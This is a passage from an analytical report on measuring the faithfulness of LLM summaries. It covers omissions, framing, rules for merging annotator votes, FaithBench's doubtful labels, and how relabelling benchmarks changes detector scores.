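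Some of the changes that the coders counted would not mislead a reader. One abstract reports that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain type, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. A strict annotator would object that the study covered only its own participants, while a lenient one would see an ordinary paraphrase. Changes of tense like this were common. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts with the simple prompt, it changed past tense to present in 41 cases but turned a description into a recommendation in only 5. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified.

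### Omission and emphasis in summaries of books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the detector that did poorly on StorySumm, looked at both unsupported claims and poor selection. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent works of fiction. These readers checked every claim in summaries by five LLMs, then commented freely on each summary as a whole. The researchers sorted the comments by type.

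| Model | Claims that readers called faithful | Summaries with omissions | Summaries that overemphasized something | Summaries that underemphasized something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 34.6% |

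The share of a model's claims that were faithful poorly predicted how often its summaries left things out. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but the share of summaries that readers criticized for omissions was 15 percentage points higher for GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims, yet tied with GPT-4 on omissions. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events. Claude 3 Opus, the best model overall, gave too much weight to the ending in at least 20% of its summaries.

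These models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may select material better. Readers did not try to list every omission, so the true rates may be higher. But the average summary was about 0.5% as long as the book, so it had to leave out nearly everything, and complaints about omissions depend on what each reader thought was important.

In medicine, the reader's purpose is clearer. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector on summaries that clinicians had written before LLMs were in wide use, to learn which facts clinicians tend to include. The detector then listed important facts that an LLM's summary had left out. Two doctors reviewed the lists for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. An omission counted if either doctor confirmed it, even if the other disagreed.

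### How often summaries change the framing

Framing is how a text guides readers' interpretation of the facts, for example through word choice and emphasis. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) used sentiment as a rough measure of framing. Four models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews, and GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the type of text.

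Most of these changes were into or out of neutral. Reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4.0% for any model on either type of text. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and still enjoys it "most of the time", but is returning it because of its limited storage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the apps, lists the faults and reports the return. GPT-4o mini classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might find the summary fair.

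Labeling errors also inflate the figure. Suppose GPT-4o mini chose the wrong label for a random 10% of texts, and was equally likely to pick either wrong label. Even if no summary changed the sentiment, the labels of source and summary would differ in 1 − (0.9² + 0.1² / 2) = 18.5% of cases. The measured rate is therefore meaningful only after allowing for the classifier's errors. All four summarizers were also small or old models.

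*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examines 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. For one article, the BBC's own summary reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary describes a "growing scandal". Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and their verdicts agreed with expert labels on 320 summaries with a kappa of 0.616. The paper then uses the expert labels to correct the framing rates calculated from the votes. The corrected rates for the BBC journalists' summaries were about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures.

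However, the study compares the models' summaries with the journalists' summaries, not with the articles. If an article treats the meat sales as a scandal, a summary that does the same is faithful to it. The study therefore shows how often models use framing, but not how often they change the article's framing.

A summary can also lose the framing of its source. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLMs and found that the models' news summaries tended towards the political centre. Some readers would welcome a neutral account of a partisan article, but it could hide how partisan the article was. They scored all the summaries with a single automatic evaluator, so any bias the evaluator has towards the centre would affect the result.

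### Whether faithfulness should include emphasis

Kim and colleagues discuss omissions and emphasis under the heading "Beyond faithfulness". On this view, both are matters of relevance, which depends on the reader. Someone with epilepsy needs to know that the evidence for cannabis is weak for that condition, while someone with chronic pain may not. If annotators can fail a summary for an omission, they must first agree on what it should have included, and they may disagree about that too. The linguists who labelled the council meetings were inconsistent on this point, as some flagged omissions and others did not.

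Some developers build this view into their detectors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a judge of clinical notes. The prompt instructs the model not to flag information that is in the transcript but missing from the note. An alternative version instructs it to flag clinically significant omissions, such as a missing allergy. The two versions can produce opposite verdicts on the same note.

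Zhang, Wan and Bansal count misleading selection as a type of unfaithfulness, though a less severe one than a statement the source doesn't entail. The main argument for this is that people often read a summary instead of the source. If the summary leaves them with a belief that the source would have corrected, it has misled them much as a false sentence would. *SoK* notes that professional fact-checkers already look for claims that are technically true but misleading.

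The objection that labels are unreliable is strongest for emphasis and weaker for certainty and scope. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders agreed closely once they had written rules to follow, and dropping a condition can make a sentence false under even the narrowest definition of faithfulness. Someone who rejects omissions as a test of faithfulness can therefore still object when a summary changes "may reduce" to "reduces".

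If a faithfulness score ignores emphasis, a model can raise it by omitting difficult material. Suppose a summary of a drug trial has four correct sentences and a fifth that garbles a warning about side effects. It scores 80%. Deleting the warning raises the score to 100%, but the reader won't learn from the summary that the drug has side effects.

Including emphasis in the same label hides why a summary failed. A developer who learns that 30.3% of a system's summaries are unfaithful can't tell whether the system makes false connections or selects badly, and the two problems need different fixes. The label also doesn't measure whether anyone was misled. Alessa and colleagues, for example, assume that a change of sentiment affects people's decisions, and leave a study of real users to future work.

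Omissions can be scored separately from unsupported claims. Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a score for whether a summary includes a particular fact from the source, such as a date or a decision. They replace the fact in the source with alternatives and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on the fact and therefore includes it. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, and warn that wording also affects the score. The method still requires someone to decide which facts a summary should contain.

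## How are doubtful judgements turned into yes-or-no labels?

Most benchmarks score detectors against two gold labels, faithful and unfaithful. When annotators disagree, or give ratings instead of verdicts, researchers need a rule for converting their judgements into one of these labels. The choice of rule can change the labels in a benchmark even when the judgements stay the same.

### Three ways to count the same votes

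Suppose three annotators check five invented summaries of the earlier news item, in which engineers closed the Forth Bridge for nine days to replace a cracked plate and then reopened it. The last three columns show which summaries count as unfaithful under three rules.

| Summary | Annotators who object | Any objection | Majority vote | Unanimous objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trains are crossing the Forth Bridge again after a nine-day closure. | 0 | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
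| B. The Forth Bridge has reopened after nine days of urgent repairs. | 1 | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| C. Trains took other routes for nine days while engineers repaired the Forth Bridge. | 1 | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| D. The Forth Bridge, near Edinburgh, has reopened after a repair. | 2 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| E. The Forth Bridge has reopened after nine weeks. | 3 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

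The share of unfaithful summaries is 80%, 40% or 20%, depending on the rule. A cautious detector might flag B, D and E, while a permissive one might flag only E.

| Rule | Cautious detector's balanced accuracy | Permissive detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Unanimous objection | 75.0% | 100% |

The permissive detector is 25 points worse under one rule and 25 points better under another.

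Labelling a summary unfaithful if any annotator objects makes sense if annotators often overlook errors, as they did in StorySumm, because only one of them has to notice the error. A majority vote protects against a single annotator who misread the source. Requiring every annotator to object keeps nearly all grey cases out of the unfaithful group, but it also keeps out any error that one annotator overlooks.

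The any-objection rule also becomes stricter as annotators are added. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of objecting to a grey-area summary, the summary will count as unfaithful 51% of the time with two annotators and 66% with three. With a majority vote among three, the figure would be 22%.

### Rules in published benchmarks

*TRUE* combines datasets that collected judgements in different ways, so *TRUE* needed several merging rules for its summarization data.

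| Dataset | What annotators gave | When a summary counts as consistent | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | All three experts gave it a 5 | 81.6% |
| FRANK | A label for each sentence | Every sentence passed a majority vote | 33.2% |
| QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail articles | A label for each sentence | Every sentence passed a majority vote | 48.1% |
| QAGS, BBC articles | A label for each sentence | Every sentence passed a majority vote | 48.5% |
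| Maynez and colleagues' data | A judgement of the whole summary | At least two of three annotators found no hallucination | 10.2% |

A SummEval summary counts as inconsistent if two experts gave it a 5 and the third gave it a 4, although a majority vote would label it consistent. Five crowd workers also rated each summary, but their ratings don't affect the label.

The rules don't explain most of the differences in the last column. SummEval has the most demanding rule and still the highest share of consistent summaries. The summaries in Maynez and colleagues' data imitate the introductory sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts missing from the rest of the article.

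The order in which researchers merge labels can also change a summary's final label. Suppose a summary has three sentences, and each of three annotators objects to a different one. Each sentence passes by two votes to one, so under the FRANK rule the summary is consistent. If the annotators had judged the whole summary instead, as Maynez and colleagues' annotators did, all three would have failed it, because each found something wrong.

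### Why longer summaries fail more often

In FRANK and QAGS, a summary counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is unfaithful. Longer summaries therefore count as unfaithful more often, even if their sentences are just as reliable. If each sentence independently has a probability p of being unfaithful, a summary of n sentences is unfaithful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In VeriGray, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful under the lenient convention and 22% under the strict one. At those rates, the formula gives the following results.

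| Sentences in the summary | Summaries that fail, lenient convention | Summaries that fail, strict convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 53% |
| 5 | 27% | 71% |
| 10 | 46% | 92% |

Summaries in VeriGray average five sentences. At that length, the choice of convention changes the failure rate by 44 percentage points, compared with 16 for a single sentence. Real errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so actual failure rates would be lower. Still, a model that writes ten-sentence summaries will look worse than an equally careful model that writes three-sentence ones, unless researchers also report errors per sentence.

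### Where to cut a five-point scale

Ratings let annotators express doubt, but researchers must decide which ratings count as faithful. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, tested detectors on DialSummEval, a benchmark in which three annotators rated the consistency of each dialogue summary from 1 to 5. They grouped the summaries by average rating and reported how many each detector classified as consistent. The table shows some of the results.

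| Detector | Average rating 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-001 | 78.4% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| DAE | 56.9% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Cohere-cmd-XL | 51.0% | 83.6% | 89.2% | 96.3% |
| PaLM2-Bison | 35.3% | 78.7% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 45.9% | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.9% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 87.9% |
| Bard | 7.8% | 9.8% | 21.2% | 42.6% |

These detectors are now obsolete, but their results show how the choice of cut-off changes measured accuracy. GPT-4 called 24.6% of the summaries with an average rating of 3.0 consistent, while DaVinci-001, DAE and Cohere-cmd-XL each called more than 80% of them consistent. GPT-4 was therefore wrong on about three quarters of these summaries if a 3.0 counts as faithful, but right on the same three quarters if it counts as unfaithful, in which case the other three detectors were each wrong on more than 80%.

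We can also work out how many summaries each group contained from the published percentages, because only certain fractions round to them. For example, every percentage in the 3.0 group matches a whole number of summaries out of 61. With these group sizes, we can calculate the balanced accuracy of two detectors at different cut-offs.

| Lowest rating group counted as faithful | Share of summaries counted as faithful | GPT-4 | PaLM2-Bison |
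|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 90% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| 3.0 | 83% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| 4.5 | 47% | 74.8% | 60.8% |
| 5.0 | 14% | 68.3% | 55.6% |

PaLM2-Bison scores slightly higher than GPT-4 with the most lenient cut-off and about 13 points lower with the strictest. Laban and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 68.4% for GPT-4 and 55.6% for PaLM2-Bison. These figures closely match the last row, so the researchers probably counted a summary as consistent only if its average rating was perfect. They also report that the two detectors' verdicts correlated almost equally well with the average rating, at 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.57 for PaLM2-Bison. PaLM2-Bison distinguished better summaries from worse ones about as well as GPT-4 did, but it accepted many with less than perfect ratings.

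A permissive detector can still look bad under a low cut-off. DaVinci-001 passed 78.4% of the summaries rated 2.0 and 88.9% of those rated 5.0, so it barely distinguished between the two groups.

Detectors that output a score also need a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. *TRUE* avoids choosing one by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. This measure does not depend on how lenient the detector is, but it requires yes-or-no gold labels, so the cut-off the researchers used to make those labels still affects the result.

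Laban and colleagues concluded that rating scales make a benchmark hard to interpret, because the exact difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear. They prefer to ask annotators whether the summary contains any inconsistency. For their benchmark, SummEdits, they made small edits to summaries they had already checked and asked whether each edit introduced an error. They estimate inter-annotator agreement at about 0.9. A yes-or-no question is easier to answer for a small edit than for a whole summary, but some cases are still doubtful. Each annotator has to choose their own cut-off, and researchers can't change it later as they could with recorded ratings. SummEdits has a "borderline" label for edits that are unclear or need subjective interpretation.

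### FaithBench's four labels

In FaithBench, annotators record doubt with labels instead of ratings. The version Bao and colleagues published in 2025 has 750 summaries of 75 passages, up from 660 summaries in the 2024 preprint. Annotators could give any part of a summary one of three labels, and any part they left unmarked counts as consistent.

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
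| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree | A train arrived 2 hours and 45 minutes late. | A train arrived nearly 3 hours late. |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. |

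About half of FaithBench's 11 annotators were graduate students in the United States and Canada, and the rest were machine learning engineers. In a pilot with 30 summaries, many sports articles used European terms that the annotators didn't know. Bao and colleagues removed such passages, so FaithBench probably contains fewer disputes about specialist knowledge than ordinary news would.

When the annotators discussed their disagreements, they could keep their original labels. Before the discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Afterwards, it was 0.749 for consistent and unwanted summaries, 0.679 with benign as a third category, and 0.582 with questionable as the third category and benign counted as consistent. These later figures measure agreement after the annotators had heard each other's reasons, not how often they would agree independently.

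Bao and colleagues used "worst-pooling", which gives each summary the worst label any annotator assigned to any part of it. They ranked the labels from best to worst as consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. To score detectors, they counted questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated and the rest as acceptable. If one annotator calls a single phrase questionable and two others see no problem, the whole summary counts as hallucinated.

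The ranking also mixes whether content is a hallucination with whether it is harmful. Benign content is clearly a hallucination but harmless, while questionable content may not be a hallucination. Someone who cares about harm to readers might prefer Bao and colleagues' order, but someone who wants to know whether the source supports a summary could reasonably rank benign as worse than questionable.

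### FaithBench under different merging rules

Tamber and colleagues later merged the FaithBench annotations differently, giving each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. The worst-pooling counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Final label | Worst label from any annotator | Most severe majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 175 | 203 |
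| Benign | 74 | 84 |
| Questionable | 77 | 67 |
| Unwanted | 424 | 396 |

A majority label can never be worse than the worst label, so 28 of the summaries that worst-pooling counts as unwanted lacked a majority for that label. The change is fairly small, perhaps because the annotators had already discussed their disagreements.

How researchers treat the middle labels matters more. Bao and colleagues ranked the ten LLMs by hallucination rate in three ways, and the table shows four of the models.

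| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | Unwanted, questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (tied 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (tied 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (tied 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 8 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Flash's if only unwanted content counts, but 13 points higher if all flagged content counts. More than a fifth of Claude's summaries contained benign additions but nothing worse. Every model's rate is high, partly because Bao and colleagues selected difficult passages.

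They scored detectors under only one rule, which counted both questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated. RAGAS, a tool that splits a summary into statements and checks each with GPT-4o, had the highest balanced accuracy at 62.3%. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 56.2%, and many detectors scored close to 50%.

Doubtful labels are not the main reason for these low scores. Bao and colleagues analysed the errors of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had called consistent. However, under worst-pooling, one annotator's label is enough to class a summary as unwanted, so a few of these may have been disputed too.

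Tamber and colleagues built a newer detector, FaithJudge, and published how often it flagged summaries with each majority label, so we can calculate its score under every rule. FaithJudge shows an LLM nine other summaries of the same passage with their human annotations, then asks it to judge a tenth. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, 38 of the 67 questionable ones, 34 of the 84 benign ones and 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

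| Labels counted as unfaithful | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Faithful summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 of 396 | 255 of 354 | 76.7% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 360 of 463 | 226 of 287 | 78.2% |
| Unwanted and benign | 356 of 480 | 205 of 270 | 75.0% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 394 of 547 | 176 of 203 | 79.4% |

FaithJudge flags roughly half of the doubtful summaries, so it is right about some of them under any rule, and its balanced accuracy therefore varies by only about four points. The share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags varies more, from 28% in the first row to 13% in the last. Tamber and colleagues report a higher score, 84.0%, because they leave out the questionable and benign summaries.

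A detector that always applied one convention would be affected more. If it flagged everything except the 203 consistent summaries, it would score 100% under the strict convention (last row). Under the lenient convention (first row), it would pass only 203 of the 354 faithful summaries and score 78.7%, 21 points lower.

### Criticism of the middle labels

Ding and colleagues argue that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently, and list four summary sentences they consider mislabelled. One says that a passage is about the 2014 Man Booker Prize. The passage doesn't give the year, but says it is the prize's 46th. Every FaithBench annotator accepted the sentence, but Ding and colleagues say that a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the date. Another sentence says that a factory's last explosion was in July 2013, and two of three annotators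 labelled it "questionable". Ding and colleagues say that this also needs outside knowledge, because the passage mentions the explosion but doesn't show that it was the most recent.

A third example weakens their case. The source says Turkey insists that a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary says that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. All the FaithBench annotators called this unwanted, but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" has more than one possible meaning. Most readers would take "its airspace" to mean Turkey's, so the annotators' label seems defensible.

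Examples from the 2024 preprint by Bao and colleagues support the criticism better. One source mentions *Finding Dory*, its director and its screenplay, but never calls it a film. The annotators labelled "film" benign because a reader can infer it. Another source, dated 22 February 2020, reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases of "the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted because the source doesn't say what the cases are. A reader could infer the disease just as easily from the date and the spread of cases, yet FaithBench counts the first summary as acceptable and the second as hallucinated.

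Four disputed sentences and a pair of examples are too few to show how common such inconsistencies are. But Bao and colleagues say that agreement on the two middle labels is low and that they need a better set of categories.

### What leaderboards do with doubtful content

Public leaderboards rely on automatic detectors. Vectara's original leaderboard defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of its summaries that a detector called HHEM flags. Tamber and colleagues describe no separate category for doubtful summaries. Whether a true statement that isn't in the source counts against a model therefore depends on what HHEM learned from its training data, and Vectara keeps the details of that training confidential.

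Vectara has since updated the leaderboard. The May 2026 version uses a commercial detector, HHEM-2.3, on more than 7,700 documents, according to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a profile of the leaderboard's code repository. Changing the detector can also change the convention. If a new version flags more inferences than the old one, hallucination rates will rise even for models that write the same summaries.

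Vectara's newer leaderboard uses FaithJudge, which is given FaithBench's benign and questionable labels as examples but still returns a yes-or-no verdict. In the test described above, it flagged 57% of the questionable summaries and 40% of the benign ones, so a model is penalized for some harmless additions but not others. Allowing "benign" as a third answer didn't solve this. FaithJudge gave that answer for 45 summaries, but the majority of annotators had chosen it for only 10 of them.

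Other leaderboards combine several judges, which reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies. Google's FACTS Grounding used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tamber and colleagues (2025). But when judges disagree, their labels need a merging rule, just as annotators' labels do. Tamber and colleagues tested a panel of four LLMs and counted a two-to-two tie as inconsistent, which is a strict rule. The panel scored 80.2%, less than the 84.0% its best member scored alone.

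### Keeping the ranking or the votes

Researchers can also keep more than two labels. Ding and colleagues rank VeriGray's labels from least to most faithful and propose a measure called ranking loss. For every pair of sentences with different labels, they check whether the detector puts the two in the right order. A reversed pair scores 1 point, a tie scores half a point, and the ranking loss is the average score across all these pairs. Random guessing gives about 50%, and GPT-5 scored 32.1%.

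A detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can't reach a ranking loss of 0%, because it leaves many pairs tied. Based on the published share of each label, even one that perfectly separated the supported sentences from all the others would have a loss of roughly 17%. The ranking is also a convention. Ding and colleagues place Ambiguous sentences below Out-Dependent ones, but someone who objects more to added facts than to unclear grammar would reverse that order.

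Another option is to publish every annotator's vote and give a detector credit for each annotator who agrees with it. In the earlier example with five summaries, the cautious and permissive detectors each agree with 11 of the 15 votes, or 73%. No detector could agree with more than 12, or 80%, because the annotators disagree with each other. The two detectors get the same score under this method, whereas any single merging rule makes one of them look better.

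The main drawback is the number of annotators needed. With three votes per summary, the measured share of objections can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If readers are evenly split, estimating that share to within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 24 votes per summary, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 96. A benchmark of FaithBench's size would need 18,000 or 72,000 judgements, compared with 2,250 at three votes per summary. Ding and colleagues present their detailed labels as a cheaper alternative to this kind of large-scale crowdsourcing, which Glockner and colleagues used for AmbiFC, a fact-checking dataset.

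Collecting extra votes only for doubtful cases would save money. If the 151 FaithBench summaries with a questionable or benign majority label each received 24 votes and the other 599 each received three, the total would be 5,421 votes. But this would miss cases where three annotators happened to agree though other readers would not.

Vote shares also can't distinguish a real error that only a third of annotators notice from a reasonable inference that a third object to, and adding annotators won't fix this. In the first case, a detector that finds the error would get less credit than one that misses it. To separate the two cases, researchers could show annotators each objection and let them vote again without seeing how others voted.

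*TRUE* argues that yes-or-no labels make datasets easier to combine and suit practical uses such as filtering out unfaithful text. A filter must accept or reject each summary, but different products need different cut-offs. A tool for summarizing medical notes might reject anything that a single annotator would question, while a news app might accept harmless additions. Developers can apply either rule to published votes, but they can't recover the votes from a single gold label.

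## What happens to detector scores when doubtful labels are removed or corrected?

Researchers who distrust a benchmark's gold labels can recheck them, correct clear mistakes and remove the items that nobody can settle. Detectors usually score higher afterwards, and their ranking can change. What the improvement means depends on what was wrong with the labels and how the researchers found the problems.

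### Random labelling errors

Suppose a detector is right about a share p of summaries, and a random share e of the gold labels are wrong. With only two labels to choose from, the detector matches the gold label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a detector is right 95% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A perfect detector would score 90%.

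Random errors shrink the differences between detectors' scores but keep the detectors in the same order. The formula can be rewritten as e + p(1 − 2e), so when e is 0.10, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8. A researcher who knows e can also recover the original score from the measured one, which here is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%.

Balanced accuracy suffers more when one class is rare. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful, and annotators mislabel 10% of each class.

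| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Really faithful | 81 | 9 |
| Really unfaithful | 1 | 9 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 summaries, 18 are labelled unfaithful, but half of those are actually faithful, and one of the 82 labelled faithful is actually unfaithful. A perfect detector would pass 81 of the 82 summaries labelled faithful but flag only 9 of the 18 labelled unfaithful, for a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. Some real benchmarks have labels this imbalanced. In the version of AggreFact-CNN that Koupaee and colleagues used, 10% of the news summaries are labelled unfaithful.

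### Errors that aren't random

The formula assumes that a detector is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong. If b is the share of summaries on which both are wrong, the general formula is:

measured accuracy = p − e + 2b

For the same detector and the same rate of label errors, measured accuracy could range from 85%, if the detector and the label are never wrong on the same summary, to 95%, if the label is wrong whenever the detector is. When a detector misses the same subtle errors as the annotators, those misses are scored as correct.

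Grey cases are a different problem because they have no agreed answer, and their labels tend to be skewed toward one verdict. In the earlier example of two detectors that differed only on circumstantial inferences, either could score higher, depending on the labelling convention. Random label errors could not separate two equally accurate detectors in this way.

### Cleaning items from 14 benchmarks

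In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how much doubtful labels affect detector scores. They took 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four of the benchmarks, with 394 items between them, consist of summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, and a fifth includes some summaries. The others cover material such as answers to questions, scientific claims and financial tables.

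Checking every item by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used LLMs to narrow the search.

1. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each item and explained their verdicts. At least one disagreed with the gold label on about 40% of the items.
2. GPT-4o mini checked the explanations with three separate prompts, which covered completeness, logic and whether each inference was justified. An item stayed in only if an explanation passed all three checks, which left 344.
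3. Two researchers read each explanation and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.
4. If both found the explanation correct and nothing debatable, they changed the gold label. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they kept the label. They classed all other items as ambiguous.

The two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the team reviewed the disagreements to correct careless errors. They finally classified 117 items as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as ones the LLM got wrong. They corrected the mislabelled items and moved the ambiguous ones into a separate set.

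In one ambiguous news summary, judging faithfulness requires knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are both names for the football club Manchester United. Other items are ambiguous because of vague wording, incomplete information in the document, or rounding, as when a summary gives "1000" for "1000.3".

The table shows macro F1 for six of the nine detectors compared. MiniCheck is a small model trained to check statements against documents, while the others are general LLMs.

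| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that label errors and ambiguity can significantly affect detector rankings. The detectors are now old, but the comparison is still useful because each one was tested on the same items before and after cleaning.

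### Separating correction from removal

The new scores reflect both corrected labels and removed items. We can estimate the effect of each because macro F1 is close to accuracy when the two classes are about the same size. The published figures imply that o1 matched the original label on only 15 of the 159 ambiguous items, and MiniCheck on 60.

| | o1 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 72.7 | 73.4 |
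| Ambiguous items removed (estimate) | 79 | 77 |
| Labels also corrected | 85.4 | 81.2 |

Removing ambiguous items and correcting labels each account for roughly half of the improvement. Removal alone would have put o1 ahead of MiniCheck.

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth after cleaning, but it was only half a point behind the fourth-placed model. That gap is smaller than each score's standard error, which is about one point with about 1,600 items.

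The fall is also weak evidence of how well MiniCheck judges summaries. On the 11 benchmarks that include the summaries, MiniCheck scored 86.7 after cleaning, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.1 but ahead of o1's 85.4. (The paper gives a lower figure for MiniCheck elsewhere, but only 86.7 fits its overall score.) On the four benchmarks made up entirely of summaries, MiniCheck nearly matched o1, averaging 79.9 to o1's 80.2. It fell behind on CoverBench (60.0 to o1's 81.9) and Hover, which both require combining several facts.

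### Why the scores on ambiguous items are so low

A macro F1 of 9.4 is much worse than the score of about 42 that coin tosses would get on the ambiguous items. Of these 159 items, 20 must have been originally labelled supported and 139 unsupported, because no other split fits the published scores of both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But o1 called 136 of the items supported, so it nearly always disagreed with the original label.

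The selection method guarantees some of this disagreement, because an item could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of the four LLMs had rejected its label. If a benchmark had labelled the Manchester United summary as supported and all four LLMs had agreed, no person would have looked at it, and it would have stayed among the clear items. The ambiguous set therefore leaves out grey cases on which all four LLMs agreed with the label.

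Seo and colleagues excluded the four LLMs from the comparison to avoid this bias. But o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may judge grey cases similarly. The low scores are good evidence that the LLMs' judgments conflict with the labels, but they can't show how detectors perform on grey cases in general.

The researchers suggest that detectors score badly because benchmarks label ambiguous cases in subtly different ways. That can explain only part of the result, since 139 of the 159 labels are the same. More likely, the labels on these items were mostly strict, the LLMs were mostly lenient, and the selection method picked out items where the two disagreed.

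They also report that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. This comparison doesn't depend on gold labels. However, all four LLMs had already agreed with the label on most of the clear items, so other LLMs would probably agree on them too.

A detector's leniency also depends on its prompt. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, the share of ambiguous items labeled as supported fell from 86% to 60% for o1 and from 56% to 39% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The examples were not drawn from the test benchmarks, but they made the models stricter about what counts as support.

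### How far to trust the corrected labels

The corrections, like the LLMs, lean towards "supported". Of the 117 corrected labels, 79 changed from unsupported to supported and 38 changed the other way. AggreFact-CNN changed the most, going from 47 items labelled unsupported to 21.

This does not necessarily mean that the original annotators were too strict. Unfaithful summaries are rare in AggreFact-CNN, and as the earlier example with 100 summaries shows, even random mistakes can make half of the labels in a rare class wrong. The researchers sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported items, so half of their sample came from the rare class.

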